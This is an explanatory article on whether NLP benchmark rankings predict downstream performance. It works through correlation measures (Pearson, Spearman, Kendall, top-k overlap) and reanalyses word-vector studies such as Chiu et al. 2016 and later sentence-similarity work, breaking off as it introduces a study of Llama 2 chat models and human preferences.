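# Do NLP Benchmark Rankings Predict Performance on Downstream Tasks?

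## What it means for a benchmark ranking to predict a downstream task

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language, including programs that translate text, search it, answer questions about it or write it. Researchers compare NLP systems using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed dataset with a scoring rule, for instance two thousand multiple-choice questions scored by the percentage a system gets right. Every system is tested on the same items, so the systems can be ranked by score, and public leaderboards display these rankings. Around 2016, the system being tested was often a set of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Later it was a model trained for one task, and now it is usually a large language model like those behind chatbots.

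People almost always want a system for some job other than the benchmark, called the downstream task, and they use the benchmark ranking to choose one. To find out whether the ranking is a good guide, researchers have to score the same systems on both the benchmark and the downstream task and compare the results.

### What people do with a ranking

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice of choosing by benchmark to tests of computer hardware. Buyers used these tests to choose among a growing range of machines, and public agencies needed them to compare vendors fairly. In the 1980s DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a standard evaluation of speech-to-text systems, and language research adopted the practice. According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, public leaderboards are now the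 main tool for comparing and procuring the most advanced language models.

Interviews with people who choose models suggest that benchmarks play a weaker role in those decisions. Hardy and colleagues spoke to 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product development and policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but they were more likely to reject a model for a bad score than to choose one for a good score. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project, but a software developer had never seen anyone launch or withhold a product because of a benchmark. Academics were the exception, since for many of them beating the benchmark was the goal.

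Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists for *The Trust Paradox*. Seven chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations, and five had barely known that leaderboards existed. Sadeghi and colleagues describe all eight as distrusting rankings but still using them to narrow the search, though in their own tally of remarks, only three used a leaderboard as a filter. The sample is too small to show how common these views and habits are, and it was recruited through one university department and its contacts.

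The interviews show that people can use a ranking to make different decisions. A buyer may want to rule out the hopeless candidates, choose between two finalists, or find the best system. A benchmark may be reliable for one of these decisions and useless for another, and the statistics researchers use to check a ranking differ in which of these decisions they are relevant to.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

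NLP researchers distinguished between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation long before leaderboards. An intrinsic evaluation scores a component on its own against a set standard in the laboratory, while an extrinsic evaluation measures what the component contributes to a complete application, often with a person using it. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) traces the distinction to work of the 1990s, including a textbook by Sparck Jones and Galliers, and illustrates it with a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. An intrinsic test checks how accurate the parser's analyses are, while an extrinsic test puts the parser inside a program that extracts answers from documents and checks how the parser affects the answers. For a program that writes summaries, an intrinsic test might check whether a summary is fluent and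 covers the key ideas, and an extrinsic test might check whether it helps someone using a search engine.

A new parser can rise in the intrinsic ranking without changing the answers that the answer-extraction program produces. The parser might improve on rare constructions that the program never uses, or the program might already work around the old parser's mistakes.

Extrinsic evaluation is difficult because it requires a working application and, frequently, users. Poliak writes that proper extrinsic tests are often infeasible in an academic lab, so researchers use intrinsic tests as an approximation. In 2020, it was still an open question whether this approximation holds, and studies of word vectors had found evidence both for and against it.

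The meaning of "extrinsic" has also broadened. Poliak counts GLUE, a collection of existing language-understanding datasets, as an extrinsic evaluation because researchers used it to see how well a general-purpose sentence encoder served other tasks. Anyone who runs a chatbot on GLUE today would just call it a benchmark. Whether a dataset is the benchmark or the downstream task therefore depends on which result someone already has and which they want to predict.

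### Three kinds of downstream task

Researchers have used three kinds of downstream tasks: a component of an application, another test set, and real use by people. These differ in how closely they match what a user wants.

Marking the names of people and companies in a text is usually one step in a larger system. A newspaper, for example, might use the marks to let readers search its archive by person. Schlangen (2021), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, calls such jobs annotation tasks and notes that their output may feed a longer chain of programs that ends in a product. More accurate marking helps the newspaper's readers only if the rest of the chain makes use of it.

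Another test set is a second dataset with its own scoring rule, such as a collection of dialogues in which the system must spot an indirect request. Using one takes less work because nobody has to build an application or recruit users. The test set may be close to the user's job or as far from it as the benchmark is, and it can resemble the benchmark in ways that have nothing to do with that job. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared commonsense benchmarks with eight downstream tasks of this kind and scored all of them as multiple choice. The uniform format keeps differences in scoring out of the comparison, but it could itself produce some agreement. They leave results in actual applications to future work.

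In real use, people ask the system their own questions and rate the replies, or use it to help with their work. This comes closest to what users want, though even a rating is only a proxy for the benefit they get. Real use can differ greatly from a test set. Hardy and colleagues interviewed a medical benchmark researcher who had found that multiple-choice results did not carry over well to clinical settings.

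Schlangen uses the term "product tasks" for tasks that have direct value to consumers, such as translation and search. A translation system is in real use only when somebody uses its translations, so scoring one on a stored file of sentences is still a benchmark test. Schlangen also pointed out that although a benchmark task gets its value from something beyond itself, the field had done little to study what success at one task implies for success at others.

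### One row per system

The standard design for such a study comes from psychology. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes an investigator who gives people a test, independently measures the outcome of interest for the same people, and computes the correlation between the two. In the NLP version, systems take the place of people, and the data form a table with one row per system, one column for the benchmark score and one for the downstream score.

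When a benchmark is correlated with a downstream task, the sample size is the number of models tested, not the number of questions in the benchmark. Gevers and Daelemans ran 23 models on HellaSwag, a test of picking the plausible continuation of an everyday scene, with about 10,000 questions. Any correlation between their HellaSwag scores and a downstream task therefore rests on 23 data points. Doubling the number of questions would make each score more precise but would not add any data points. The effective sample size may be smaller than 23, because the models come from six families, and models in a family share data and methods, so they are not independent observations.

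The number of test questions does affect how precise each score is. If a system gets 80% right on 10,000 questions, the standard error of that score is 0.4 percentage points. On 31 questions, the size of the smallest downstream set in the same study, it is about 7 points. Two systems whose true abilities differ by 3 points could easily swap ranks on a set that small. This noise tends to obscure a real correlation between benchmark and downstream scores. With few systems, it can also produce a high correlation by chance, which is why *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) warns that a high correlation may not hold if the data are collected again.

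### Measuring the agreement

Suppose five systems have these scores, each out of 100.

| System | Benchmark score | Downstream score | Benchmark rank | Downstream rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 85 | 74 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 80 | 72 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 75 | 66 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 50 | 40 | 5 | 5 |

**Pearson's r** works on the scores themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line. With $x_i$ for the benchmark score of system $i$, $y_i$ for its downstream score, and bars for averages,

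$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \; \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation, r, ranges from −1 to 1. The five systems average 76 on the benchmark and 64.4 on the downstream task. System A is 14 points above average on the benchmark and 5.6 above average downstream, and the product of these deviations is 14 × 5.6 = 78.4. The products for all five systems sum to 828. The squared deviations sum to 970 on the benchmark and 779.2 downstream, so r = 828 / √(970 × 779.2), or about 0.95.

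The benchmark looks excellent mainly because system E lies far below the others in both columns, and so supplies 634.4 of the 828, more than three quarters. The straight line that best fits these points predicts a downstream score of about 76 for A, the top system on the benchmark, but A scored 70. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), a study of how well automatic scores for machine translation match human judgement, shows that one outlying system can create the appearance of a strong correlation where there is none, or hide a real one.

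**Spearman's rho** is Pearson's r computed on the ranks. When no two systems tie, it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of systems and $d_i$ is the difference between a system's two ranks. A drops two places and B and C each rise one, so the squared differences sum to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. If systems tie, each takes the average of the ranks they share, and one applies the formula for r to those ranks.

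Gevers and Daelemans chose Spearman's rho because people selecting a model need to know whether the systems that rank high on the benchmark also rank high downstream. But rho ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so swapping two systems half a point apart lowers it as much as swapping two systems 20 points apart. For that reason, the annual machine-translation conference whose data *Tangled up in BLEU* examines had switched from Spearman's measure to Pearson's in 2014, although Pearson's has its own weakness.

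**Kendall's tau** looks at systems two at a time. Let $P$ be the number of pairs that both columns put in the same order and $Q$ the number that they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{P-Q}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Five systems make ten pairs. The benchmark orders eight pairs correctly and two incorrectly (A against B and A against C), so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. Unlike the other correlations, τ converts directly to the share of pairs in the right order, which is (1 + τ)/2 when there are no ties. Here that share is 80%, so if two of the five systems are drawn at random, there is an 80% chance that the benchmark ranks the better one higher.

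Ties need a correction, and the usual one goes by the name tau-b:

$$\tau_b = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T_x)(P+Q+T_y)}}$$

Here $T_x$ counts the pairs that tie only on the benchmark, and $T_y$ counts those that tie only downstream. If A had tied with C at 72 downstream, $P$ would be 8, $Q$ would be 1 and $T_y$ would be 1, which gives 7/√(9 × 10), or about 0.74.

**Top-k overlap** ignores everything below the top of the list. Take the set $X_k$ of the best $k$ systems on the benchmark and the set $Y_k$ of the best $k$ downstream, and divide the number of systems in both sets by the number in either. Statisticians call this ratio the Jaccard index:

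$$J_k = \frac{|X_k \cap Y_k|}{|X_k \cup Y_k|}$$

For the single best system the overlap is 0, because A wins the benchmark and B wins the downstream task. For the best two it is 1/3, because only B is in both pairs. For the best three it is 1, because both lists contain A, B and C, though in different orders. The index falls quickly as the lists share fewer systems. Two lists of three score only 0.5 when they share two systems, and 0.2 when they share one. Some overlap is also expected by chance. Two random lists of three overlap by 0.46 on average when drawn from five systems and by 0.08 when drawn from 23, so a top-three overlap means little unless the number of systems compared is known.

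Now remove E, as a buyer would who had already decided that it was too weak to consider.

| Measure | Question it answers | All five systems | Without E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | Do the scores move together? | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Spearman's rho | Does the order hold? | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Kendall's tau | How often does the benchmark order a pair correctly? | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Top-1 overlap | Does the benchmark find the best system? | 0 | 0 |

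Nothing about A, B, C or D has changed, yet every correlation has dropped sharply. E was the easy case, and it gave the benchmark four correctly ordered pairs for free. The fall in correlation that comes from comparing only systems of similar strength has a name, restriction of range. It matters here because people choosing a system are usually comparing similar ones. (With four or five systems the confidence interval around any of these figures would also be enormous.)

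This benchmark works very well for weeding out failures, the use that Hardy and colleagues heard about most, because it puts E last by a wide margin and E is also last downstream. But it fails to identify the best system. A buyer who trusts it takes A and gives up 4 downstream points compared with B. None of the four measures shows that loss, which is the number that matters for many buyers. If B led A by only a tenth of a point downstream, the ranks, and therefore rho, tau and the overlap, could all stay the same, but the mistake would hardly matter.

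### Criterion validity

Criterion validity is how well scores on a test predict an outcome outside the test, called the criterion. Many researchers, including Gevers and Daelemans, also use the term "predictive validity". Cronbach and Meehl reserved "predictive" for cases where the criterion is measured some time after the test, and used "concurrent" where the two are measured at about the same time. By their definition, most NLP studies are concurrent, because the researchers run the benchmark and the downstream task together.

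Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who tests job applicants with blocks. The employer cares only whether the score predicts something about the work, not whether a worker can manipulate blocks. A test can therefore have criterion validity even if nobody can say what ability it measures. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) make the same point about language models in *Measurement to Meaning*. If scores on mathematical olympiad problems reliably predict scores on textbook linear algebra, people may use them for that purpose while still disagreeing about whether the olympiad measures "mathematical reasoning". That disagreement is about construct validity, which needs different evidence.

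Criterion validity requires scores on the downstream task as well as on the benchmark. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, imagines someone choosing a language model to fill in tax forms based on its reasoning scores. That person first has to check that the scores correlate strongly with skill at filling in the forms. Often nobody has done this kind of check. Salaudeen and colleagues reviewed the evidence published with GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and found no test of whether its scores predict later performance on specialised assessments. They suggest correlating GPQA scores with results on real graduate examinations.

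A high correlation between two benchmarks is a different finding from a benchmark ranking predicting a downstream task, and the literature does not always distinguish the two. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) requires an external criterion that is not itself a test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) groups criterion validity with correlations between tests for similar phenomena and treats prediction of future performance separately. *One Capability or Many?* uses "predictive validity" for a test that forecasts scores on some benchmarks from scores on others, with no external criterion. Readers who see "criterion validity" or "predictive validity" therefore have to check what the benchmark scores are being compared with.

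This difference matters because agreement among benchmarks can be circular. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) illustrates this with an invented benchmark, "IntelliBench". Its makers claim that it measures general intelligence because models that do well on older intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. If the older benchmarks never measured intelligence, the correlation is evidence that IntelliBench doesn't either.

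A new benchmark does not inherit an older benchmark's proven link to the job just because the two are correlated. Cronbach and Meehl allowed this inference only where two tests correlate so highly that neither has any reliable variation of its own. Even fairly high correlations can leave the link uncertain. If a new benchmark has a Pearson correlation of 0.8 with an old one, and the old one has a correlation of 0.6 with performance on the job, the correlation between the new benchmark and the job could be anything from 0 to 0.96.

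When the downstream task is itself a test set, the calculations are the same whether the second dataset represents a job somebody needs done or is just another benchmark. Such a study is evidence of criterion validity to the extent that there is some reason, beyond the scores themselves, to care about performance on the second dataset.

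## Word-similarity tests and tagging tasks, 2016

In the mid-2010s, many NLP programs started by turning each word into a word vector, and researchers proposed dozens of new ways to make the vectors every year. Training a full program on every set of vectors was slow, so people usually compared the sets on word-similarity tests, which are quick to run. *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance* (Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo, 2016) checked whether the vectors that scored best on those tests also worked best in three downstream tasks. On most of the tests, vectors with higher scores tended to do worse in the downstream tasks.

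Large language models now do most of this work, so hardly anyone needs the result to choose a system today. But the study's data fit in one small table, which shows that a near-perfect correlation can be almost useless to a buyer.

### Word vectors and word-similarity tests

A program learns word vectors from a large body of text, and each vector usually has between 50 and 300 numbers. Chiu and colleagues used skip-gram, which trains a small neural network to predict the words that occur near a given word. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors. For example, "cat" and "dog" both occur near "vet" and "fed", so their vectors lie close together.

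The window size sets how near a neighbour has to be to count. In the sentence "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", a window of 1 around "discovers" includes only "scientist" and "star". A window of 3 also includes "telescope".

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

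which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

A word-similarity test is a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. One of the most popular, WordSim-353, has 353 pairs rated from 0 to 10. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) gives some examples: money and cash score 9.15, lad and brother 4.46, and stock and jaguar 0.92. To score a set of word vectors, researchers rank the pairs by the cosine between their vectors and compute Spearman's rho between that ranking and the human one.

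The benchmark score is therefore a correlation across word pairs. Chiu and colleagues then correlated the benchmark scores with the downstream scores across sets of vectors.

### Nine sets of vectors and three tagging tasks

The nine systems in the study were sets of skip-gram vectors, all trained on the same 3.8 billion words of English, mostly from Wikipedia. They differed only in window size, which ranged from 1 to 30.

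The downstream tasks were three kinds of tagging. Part-of-speech tagging labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Chunking groups words into short phrases, such as noun phrases. Named entity recognition marks the names of people, places and organisations. All three can serve as components of larger applications, but Chiu and colleagues scored them only on standard test sets, not within an application.

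The researchers fed each set of vectors into the same simple neural network, which takes five words at a time as input. They kept the vectors fixed during training because adjusting them would have made the differences between the sets less clear.

The table gives the scores for three of the similarity tests and all three tasks. Part-of-speech scores are percentages of words labelled correctly. The scores for the other two tasks are F-scores, which combine the share of marked phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases that the tagger found.

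| Window size | WordSim-353 | MTurk-771 | SimLex-999 | Part of speech | Chunking | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6211 | 0.5890 | 0.3439 | 96.91 | 91.43 | 85.22 |
| 2 | 0.6524 | 0.6012 | 0.3300 | 96.80 | 90.70 | 84.73 |
| 4 | 0.6658 | 0.6060 | 0.3177 | 96.72 | 90.58 | 84.74 |
| 5 | 0.6732 | 0.6055 | 0.3144 | 96.74 | 90.52 | 84.75 |
| 8 | 0.6839 | 0.6047 | 0.3005 | 96.54 | 89.82 | 84.74 |
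| 16 | 0.6991 | 0.6007 | 0.2909 | 96.14 | 88.21 | 84.10 |
| 20 | 0.6994 | 0.5962 | 0.2873 | 95.92 | 87.61 | 84.32 |
| 25 | 0.7002 | 0.5931 | 0.2811 | 95.60 | 86.94 | 83.99 |
| 30 | 0.6981 | 0.5933 | 0.2705 | 95.31 | 86.04 | 83.74 |

Tagging performance gets worse as the context window widens, while WordSim-353 scores mostly improve. For the eight similarity tests in the main comparison, Spearman's rho with the three tasks is as follows.

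| Similarity test | Part of speech | Chunking | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | −0.88 | −0.90 | −0.75 |
| MC-30 | −0.90 | −0.87 | −0.77 |
| MEN | −0.97 | −0.98 | −0.83 |
| MTurk-287 | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.29 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Rare Word | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.19 |
| YP-130 | −0.88 | −0.82 | −0.93 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Six of the eight tests correlate negatively with all three tasks. Only SimLex-999 has a strong positive correlation. Its ranking matches the part-of-speech ranking except that windows 4 and 5 are swapped. The squared rank differences therefore sum to 2, and Spearman's rho is 1 − 12/720, or 0.98. Of the 36 pairs of vector sets, 35 are in the same order in both rankings, so Kendall's tau is 34/36, or 0.94.

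Four of these figures differ from those Chiu and colleagues printed. Their Rare Word row repeats the MTurk-287 row (−0.50, −0.57 and −0.29), presumably because of a copying error, but their published scores give −0.40, −0.42 and −0.19. They also printed −0.50 for YP-130 against part-of-speech tagging, where their scores give −0.88. These differences don't change the sign of any figure, so the count of six negative tests is unaffected.

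However, the scores contradict one of their conclusions, that choosing vectors at random would be better than relying on any of the six negative tests. The conclusion holds for WordSim-353, whose top choice, window 25, scores 86.94 on chunking, while a random choice would average 89.1 and the best set scores 91.43. But the top choice on Rare Word, window 5, beats the random average on all three tasks, even though the Rare Word ranking is poor overall.

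### Similarity and relatedness

Chiu and colleagues attributed the pattern to the difference between similarity and relatedness. Similar words, such as "male" and "man", mean nearly the same thing, while related words, such as "computer" and "keyboard", refer to different things that belong to the same situations. Most of the tests mix the two. MEN, for example, gives high ratings to both the near-synonyms "stair" and "staircase" and the merely associated "rain" and "storm". SimLex-999 was the exception, because its makers designed it to give low scores to related but dissimilar words.

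A wide context window takes in words from the same topic, so the vectors for "rain" and "storm" end up close together, which raises scores on tests that reward relatedness. A narrow window takes in only the nearest words, which depend more on a word's grammatical role. That role is much more useful than topic for tagging a word as a noun or a verb. Widening the window should therefore improve scores on most similarity tests and hurt tagging.

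Chiu and colleagues could check this explanation because other researchers had already divided WordSim-353 into similar pairs and related pairs. Between window 1 and window 30, the score rose from 0.54 to 0.65 on the related pairs, but only from 0.75 to 0.78 on the similar pairs. Chiu and colleagues took the smaller rise on the similar pairs as some support for their explanation.

The scores give fairly weak support to the idea that separating similarity from relatedness explains the SimLex-999 result. They imply a rho with chunking of −0.95 for the related pairs and −0.57 for the similar pairs. Separating out relatedness helps, but a test made up of similar pairs still ranks the vectors largely in the wrong order, so something else about SimLex-999 must also have mattered.

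### Systems that differ in one setting

SimLex-999 scores fall every time the window widens, so ranking the nine sets by SimLex-999 gives the same order as ranking them by window size, narrowest first. Ranking by window size therefore produces the same three correlations, 0.98, 1.00 and 0.85. In this experiment SimLex-999 had no incremental validity, meaning that it added no predictive information beyond the window size, which the researchers had set themselves.

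The nine systems differ only in window size, so each correlation compares two scores that both vary with it. Chunking performance falls steadily as the window widens, so anything else that steadily rises or falls with window size will have a rho of −1 or 1 with it. One example is the computing needed to train the vectors, which has nothing to do with how well they represent meaning.

MTurk-771's correlation with chunking depends heavily on which window sizes Chiu and colleagues tested. Its scores rise up to window 4 and then decline, apart from a tiny upturn at the end. Its rho with chunking is −1 over windows 1, 2 and 4, but 0.96 over windows 4 to 30. The overall rho of 0.28 combines these opposite trends, so it would change if they had trained more or fewer sets with narrow windows. Dropping window 1 alone raises it to 0.83.

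Some of the downstream differences are also too small to rely on. The named-entity scores for windows 2, 4, 5 and 8 lie within 0.02 points of each other, yet they fill four places in a ranking of nine. In part-of-speech tagging, windows 4 and 5 are also 0.02 points apart, or about 26 words in a test set of nearly 130,000. Retraining the same network from a different random start could easily reverse rankings based on such small differences. In chunking, however, the score falls by 5.4 points between the narrowest and widest windows, which is too large a drop to be noise.

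Because this study varied only window size, anyone building a tagger in 2016 could learn from it that a narrow window was better and that WordSim-353 would mislead them about which to choose. Most people, however, were choosing between vectors made by different methods. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) objected in *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* that people seldom compare vectors that differ in window size alone, and that the conclusion might therefore be biased. Nine sets of vectors would be a small sample even if they were independent, and because these differ only in window size, they are closer to a single observation of its effect.

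### Other doubts about the tests

Chiu and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop in Berlin in August 2016, where Faruqui and colleagues presented a broader critique of word-similarity tests. Faruqui and colleagues collected reasons to distrust the tests rather than running a new comparison. They cited earlier studies that had found no strong correlation with text classification, parsing or sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative).

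Several of their reasons concern what the human ratings mean. In WordSim-353, "cup" and "coffee" are rated more similar than "car" and "train", so vectors that correctly separate a drink from a container score worse. "Bank" and "money" are rated 8.5, which makes sense only if "bank" never means the side of a river.

The datasets also had no separate portion for tuning, so anyone who adjusted vectors to raise the score was tuning on the test itself. The ten datasets listed average only 781 word pairs, and papers seldom checked whether one set of vectors was significantly better than another. Words of similar frequency also tend to have higher cosine similarity than their meanings justify.

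Faruqui and colleagues advised comparing word vectors on the downstream task itself until somebody found a better intrinsic test. Different tasks would then produce different rankings, which they did not see as a problem because different vectors capture different kinds of information.

### A test built to predict other tasks

Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer (2016) proposed QVEC-CCA, an intrinsic test designed to predict downstream results, in *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations*. It uses dictionaries and texts that linguists have annotated by hand instead of ratings of word pairs.

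The first step is to build a table with one row for each of 4,199 nouns and verbs and one column for each of 41 broad categories of meaning, such as animal, food or motion. Each entry is the share of a word's uses that annotators assigned to that category. For example, they labeled "chicken" as food in 67% of its uses and as an animal in 33%. If a set of vectors represents meaning well, these categories should be recoverable from the vectors.

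Canonical correlation analysis, the "CCA" in the name, measures how far this is possible. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in each word's vector and a weighted sum of the same word's category entries, and it searches for the weights that make the two sums correlate as highly as possible across words. If $\mathbf{X}$ holds the vectors, $\mathbf{S}$ holds the category table, and $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ are the two lists of weights, the score is

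$$\text{QVEC-CCA} = \max_{\mathbf{v},\,\mathbf{w}} \; r\!\left(\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{v},\; \mathbf{S}^{\top}\mathbf{w}\right)$$

where $r$ is Pearson's correlation.

Tsvetkov and colleagues compared how well QVEC-CCA and three word-similarity tests predicted performance on downstream tasks, using 21 sets of word vectors made by several methods. QVEC-CCA scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with performance on sentiment analysis, compared with 0.46 to 0.55 for the word-similarity tests. For metaphor detection, the correlation was 0.73 for QVEC-CCA and 0.25 to 0.49 for the word-similarity tests. For sorting newsgroup posts by topic, QVEC-CCA had almost no advantage, with a correlation of 0.77 compared with 0.76 for the word-similarity test MEN.

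Tsvetkov and colleagues built a second table for part-of-speech tagging, with the parts of speech as its columns. The correlation with tagging performance was still only 0.23, which does not fit their description of their correlations as consistently moderate to high. Since even a test made from part-of-speech labels could hardly predict part-of-speech tagging, a better choice of word pairs is unlikely to have made the similarity tests good predictors of that task.

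The same experiment is an early check on SimLex-999, whose correlation with part-of-speech tagging was 0.20 over these 21 sets, compared with 0.98 over Chiu and colleagues' nine. WordSim-353 correlated negatively with part-of-speech tagging (−0.38) and positively with parsing (0.68), although both tasks involve grammar.

### Comparisons of more varied vectors

Later studies compared vectors that differed in more than window size, and most of them found positive correlations. The clearest contrast comes from Wang and colleagues, who reused Chiu and colleagues' tagger and the same three tagging datasets but compared six methods of making vectors, all trained on the same Wikipedia text, instead of nine window sizes. Their scores give a rho of 0.94 between WordSim-353 and chunking, where Chiu and colleagues had −0.90. The rho between SimLex-999 and part-of-speech tagging is only 0.26. With six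 systems neither figure is at all precise, but WordSim-353 appears to be the better predictor here, roughly the reverse of Chiu and colleagues' result.

Wang and colleagues based their own conclusions on sixteen sets of vectors: those six, two more that others had already trained, and a statistically adjusted copy of each of the eight. Across the sixteen, no intrinsic test had a high Pearson correlation with any of the tagging tasks, which they attributed to word meaning playing only a minor part in tagging. Similarity tests did better at predicting machine translation, and analogy tests (king is to man as queen is to what?) did better at predicting sentiment analysis. The sixteen sets are not independent, since half are adjusted copies of the other half.

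Qiu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluations of word embeddings*, studied Chinese vectors trained on different collections of text and with different kinds of context. They found that the intrinsic tests correlated strongly with both named entity recognition and sentiment classification. Their results may differ from those of Chiu and colleagues because vectors trained on more or better text tend to be better at everything, which alone can produce a positive correlation, whereas widening the window improves vectors for one purpose and worsens them for another.

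*SWOW-8500* (Thawani, Srivastava and Singh, 2019) also reported a good correlation between similarity tests and downstream tasks, "contrary to past reports". It compared six sets of vectors, one of which was random numbers. Another set, of an older kind made by counting which words occur together, scored far below the remaining four on nearly everything. Scores on WordSim-353 and chunking correlate with a rho of 0.94 over all six sets, but these two sets were easy to rank, so the result mainly shows that the tests can separate good vectors from useless ones.

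Thawani and colleagues also let the network adjust the vectors during training, which Chiu and colleagues had ruled out. Random vectors then matched the others in question classification and came first in sentiment analysis, with 66.4% against 64.8% for the best non-random set. They still ranked last in chunking and part-of-speech tagging. So the choice of vectors, which the similarity tests were meant to guide, no longer mattered for some tasks.

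Rogers, Hosur Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky (2018) ran the largest of these comparisons in *What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance*. They pointed out that Chiu and colleagues had only nine data points and had looked only at tagging. They tested 60 sets of vectors, covering three training methods, four kinds of context and five vector lengths, on eight downstream tasks. The intrinsic tests had low correlations with the three tagging tasks Chiu and colleagues had used, but correlated positively with all five others: two kinds of sentiment analysis, telling subjective from objective sentences, classifying the relation between two nouns, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

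*Just Rank* (Wang, Kuo and Li, 2022) found much the same for text classification. It correlated scores on nine existing similarity tests with performance on ten downstream tasks, and every correlation was positive, from 0.02 to 0.82. SimLex-999 had an unremarkable correlation of 0.47 with one standard sentiment dataset. Rare Word had the highest correlation with that dataset, 0.82, although it was one of the six tests that had correlated negatively with task performance in 2016.

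The evidence supports a narrower claim than the title of Chiu and colleagues' paper. Word-similarity tests were moderately predictive of performance on tasks that depend on word meaning, but unreliable for tagging. The strongly negative correlations appeared when only the window size varied, and the success of SimLex-999 did not extend to more varied vectors.

### From words to sentences

By the end of the decade, researchers were also using similarity tests to compare models that represent whole sentences. The standard benchmark, STS, contains pairs of sentences that people have rated from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent). In *Why is sentence similarity benchmark not predictive of application-oriented task performance?*, Abe, Yokoi and colleagues (2022) tested how well STS predicts performance on two tasks its creators had in mind.

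One job was grading machine translation. A similarity model scores each translation by comparing it with a reference translation, and it does well if its scores agree with human ratings. The other was passage retrieval, where a model sorts 1,000 passages by relevance to a search query. Both are components of real applications, but here too the researchers used stored test sets.

Across 23 models, Spearman's rho between STS and translation grading was 0.40. For retrieval it was 0.83, excluding two models that took too long to run. STS therefore predicted retrieval performance fairly well, despite the paper's title.

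Six of the 23 models were versions of BERTScore, a method designed for grading generated text. The best of them scored 0.55 on STS, compared with 0.86 for the leading model, but beat that model on translation grading by 0.76 to 0.66. These specialised tools could account for much of the low correlation.

Abe and colleagues looked for causes in the data and examined three:

- **Sentence length.** STS sentences are short. The correlation with translation grading fell as the translations got longer, but there was no such trend for retrieval.
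- **Vocabulary.** In retrieval, rho was 0.85 on the texts whose words nearly all appear in STS and 0.67 on those with the least overlap. In translation grading the two figures were almost identical, at 0.27 and 0.28.
- **Fineness of the ratings.** Someone grading good translations has to separate sentences that all mean nearly the same thing. Only the STS pairs rated above 3 had a high correlation with translation grading throughout. Results on the less similar pairs were close to uncorrelated with it, or negatively correlated.

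The third cause is the most directly relevant to building a benchmark. In one example, the reference translation was "Fresh fruit was replaced with cheaper dried fruit", and the machine translation was "Fresh fruit is cheap dried fruit instead". The two share most of their words, but human raters scored the machine translation well below average. Many STS items test much coarser distinctions, which someone grading translations never has to make.

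*Just Rank* proposed a remedy along these lines the same year. Its test, EvalRank, keeps only the most similar quarter of the word pairs from existing datasets and checks whether each word is closer to its partner than to some 22,000 other words. The best version of EvalRank had a rho of 0.93 with scores on the sentiment dataset, compared with 0.47 for SimLex-999. Its rho was only 0.31 with scores on a paraphrase dataset, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

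## Four chat models, 160 benchmarks and human preferences

Chatbot developers want to know whether people will like a model's replies. Asking people is slow and expensive, so it would help if ordinary benchmarks could predict their preferences. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) compared scores on 160 benchmarks with the preferences of 2,104 paid raters and concluded that most of the benchmarks correlate strongly with those preferences.

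The study tested only four models, all from one family and differing mainly in size. With so few systems, a perfect correlation is weak evidence, for statistical reasons that apply to any comparison of rankings.

### The models, the raters and the benchmarks

The four systems were the chat versions of Llama 2, a model family from Meta. They had 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

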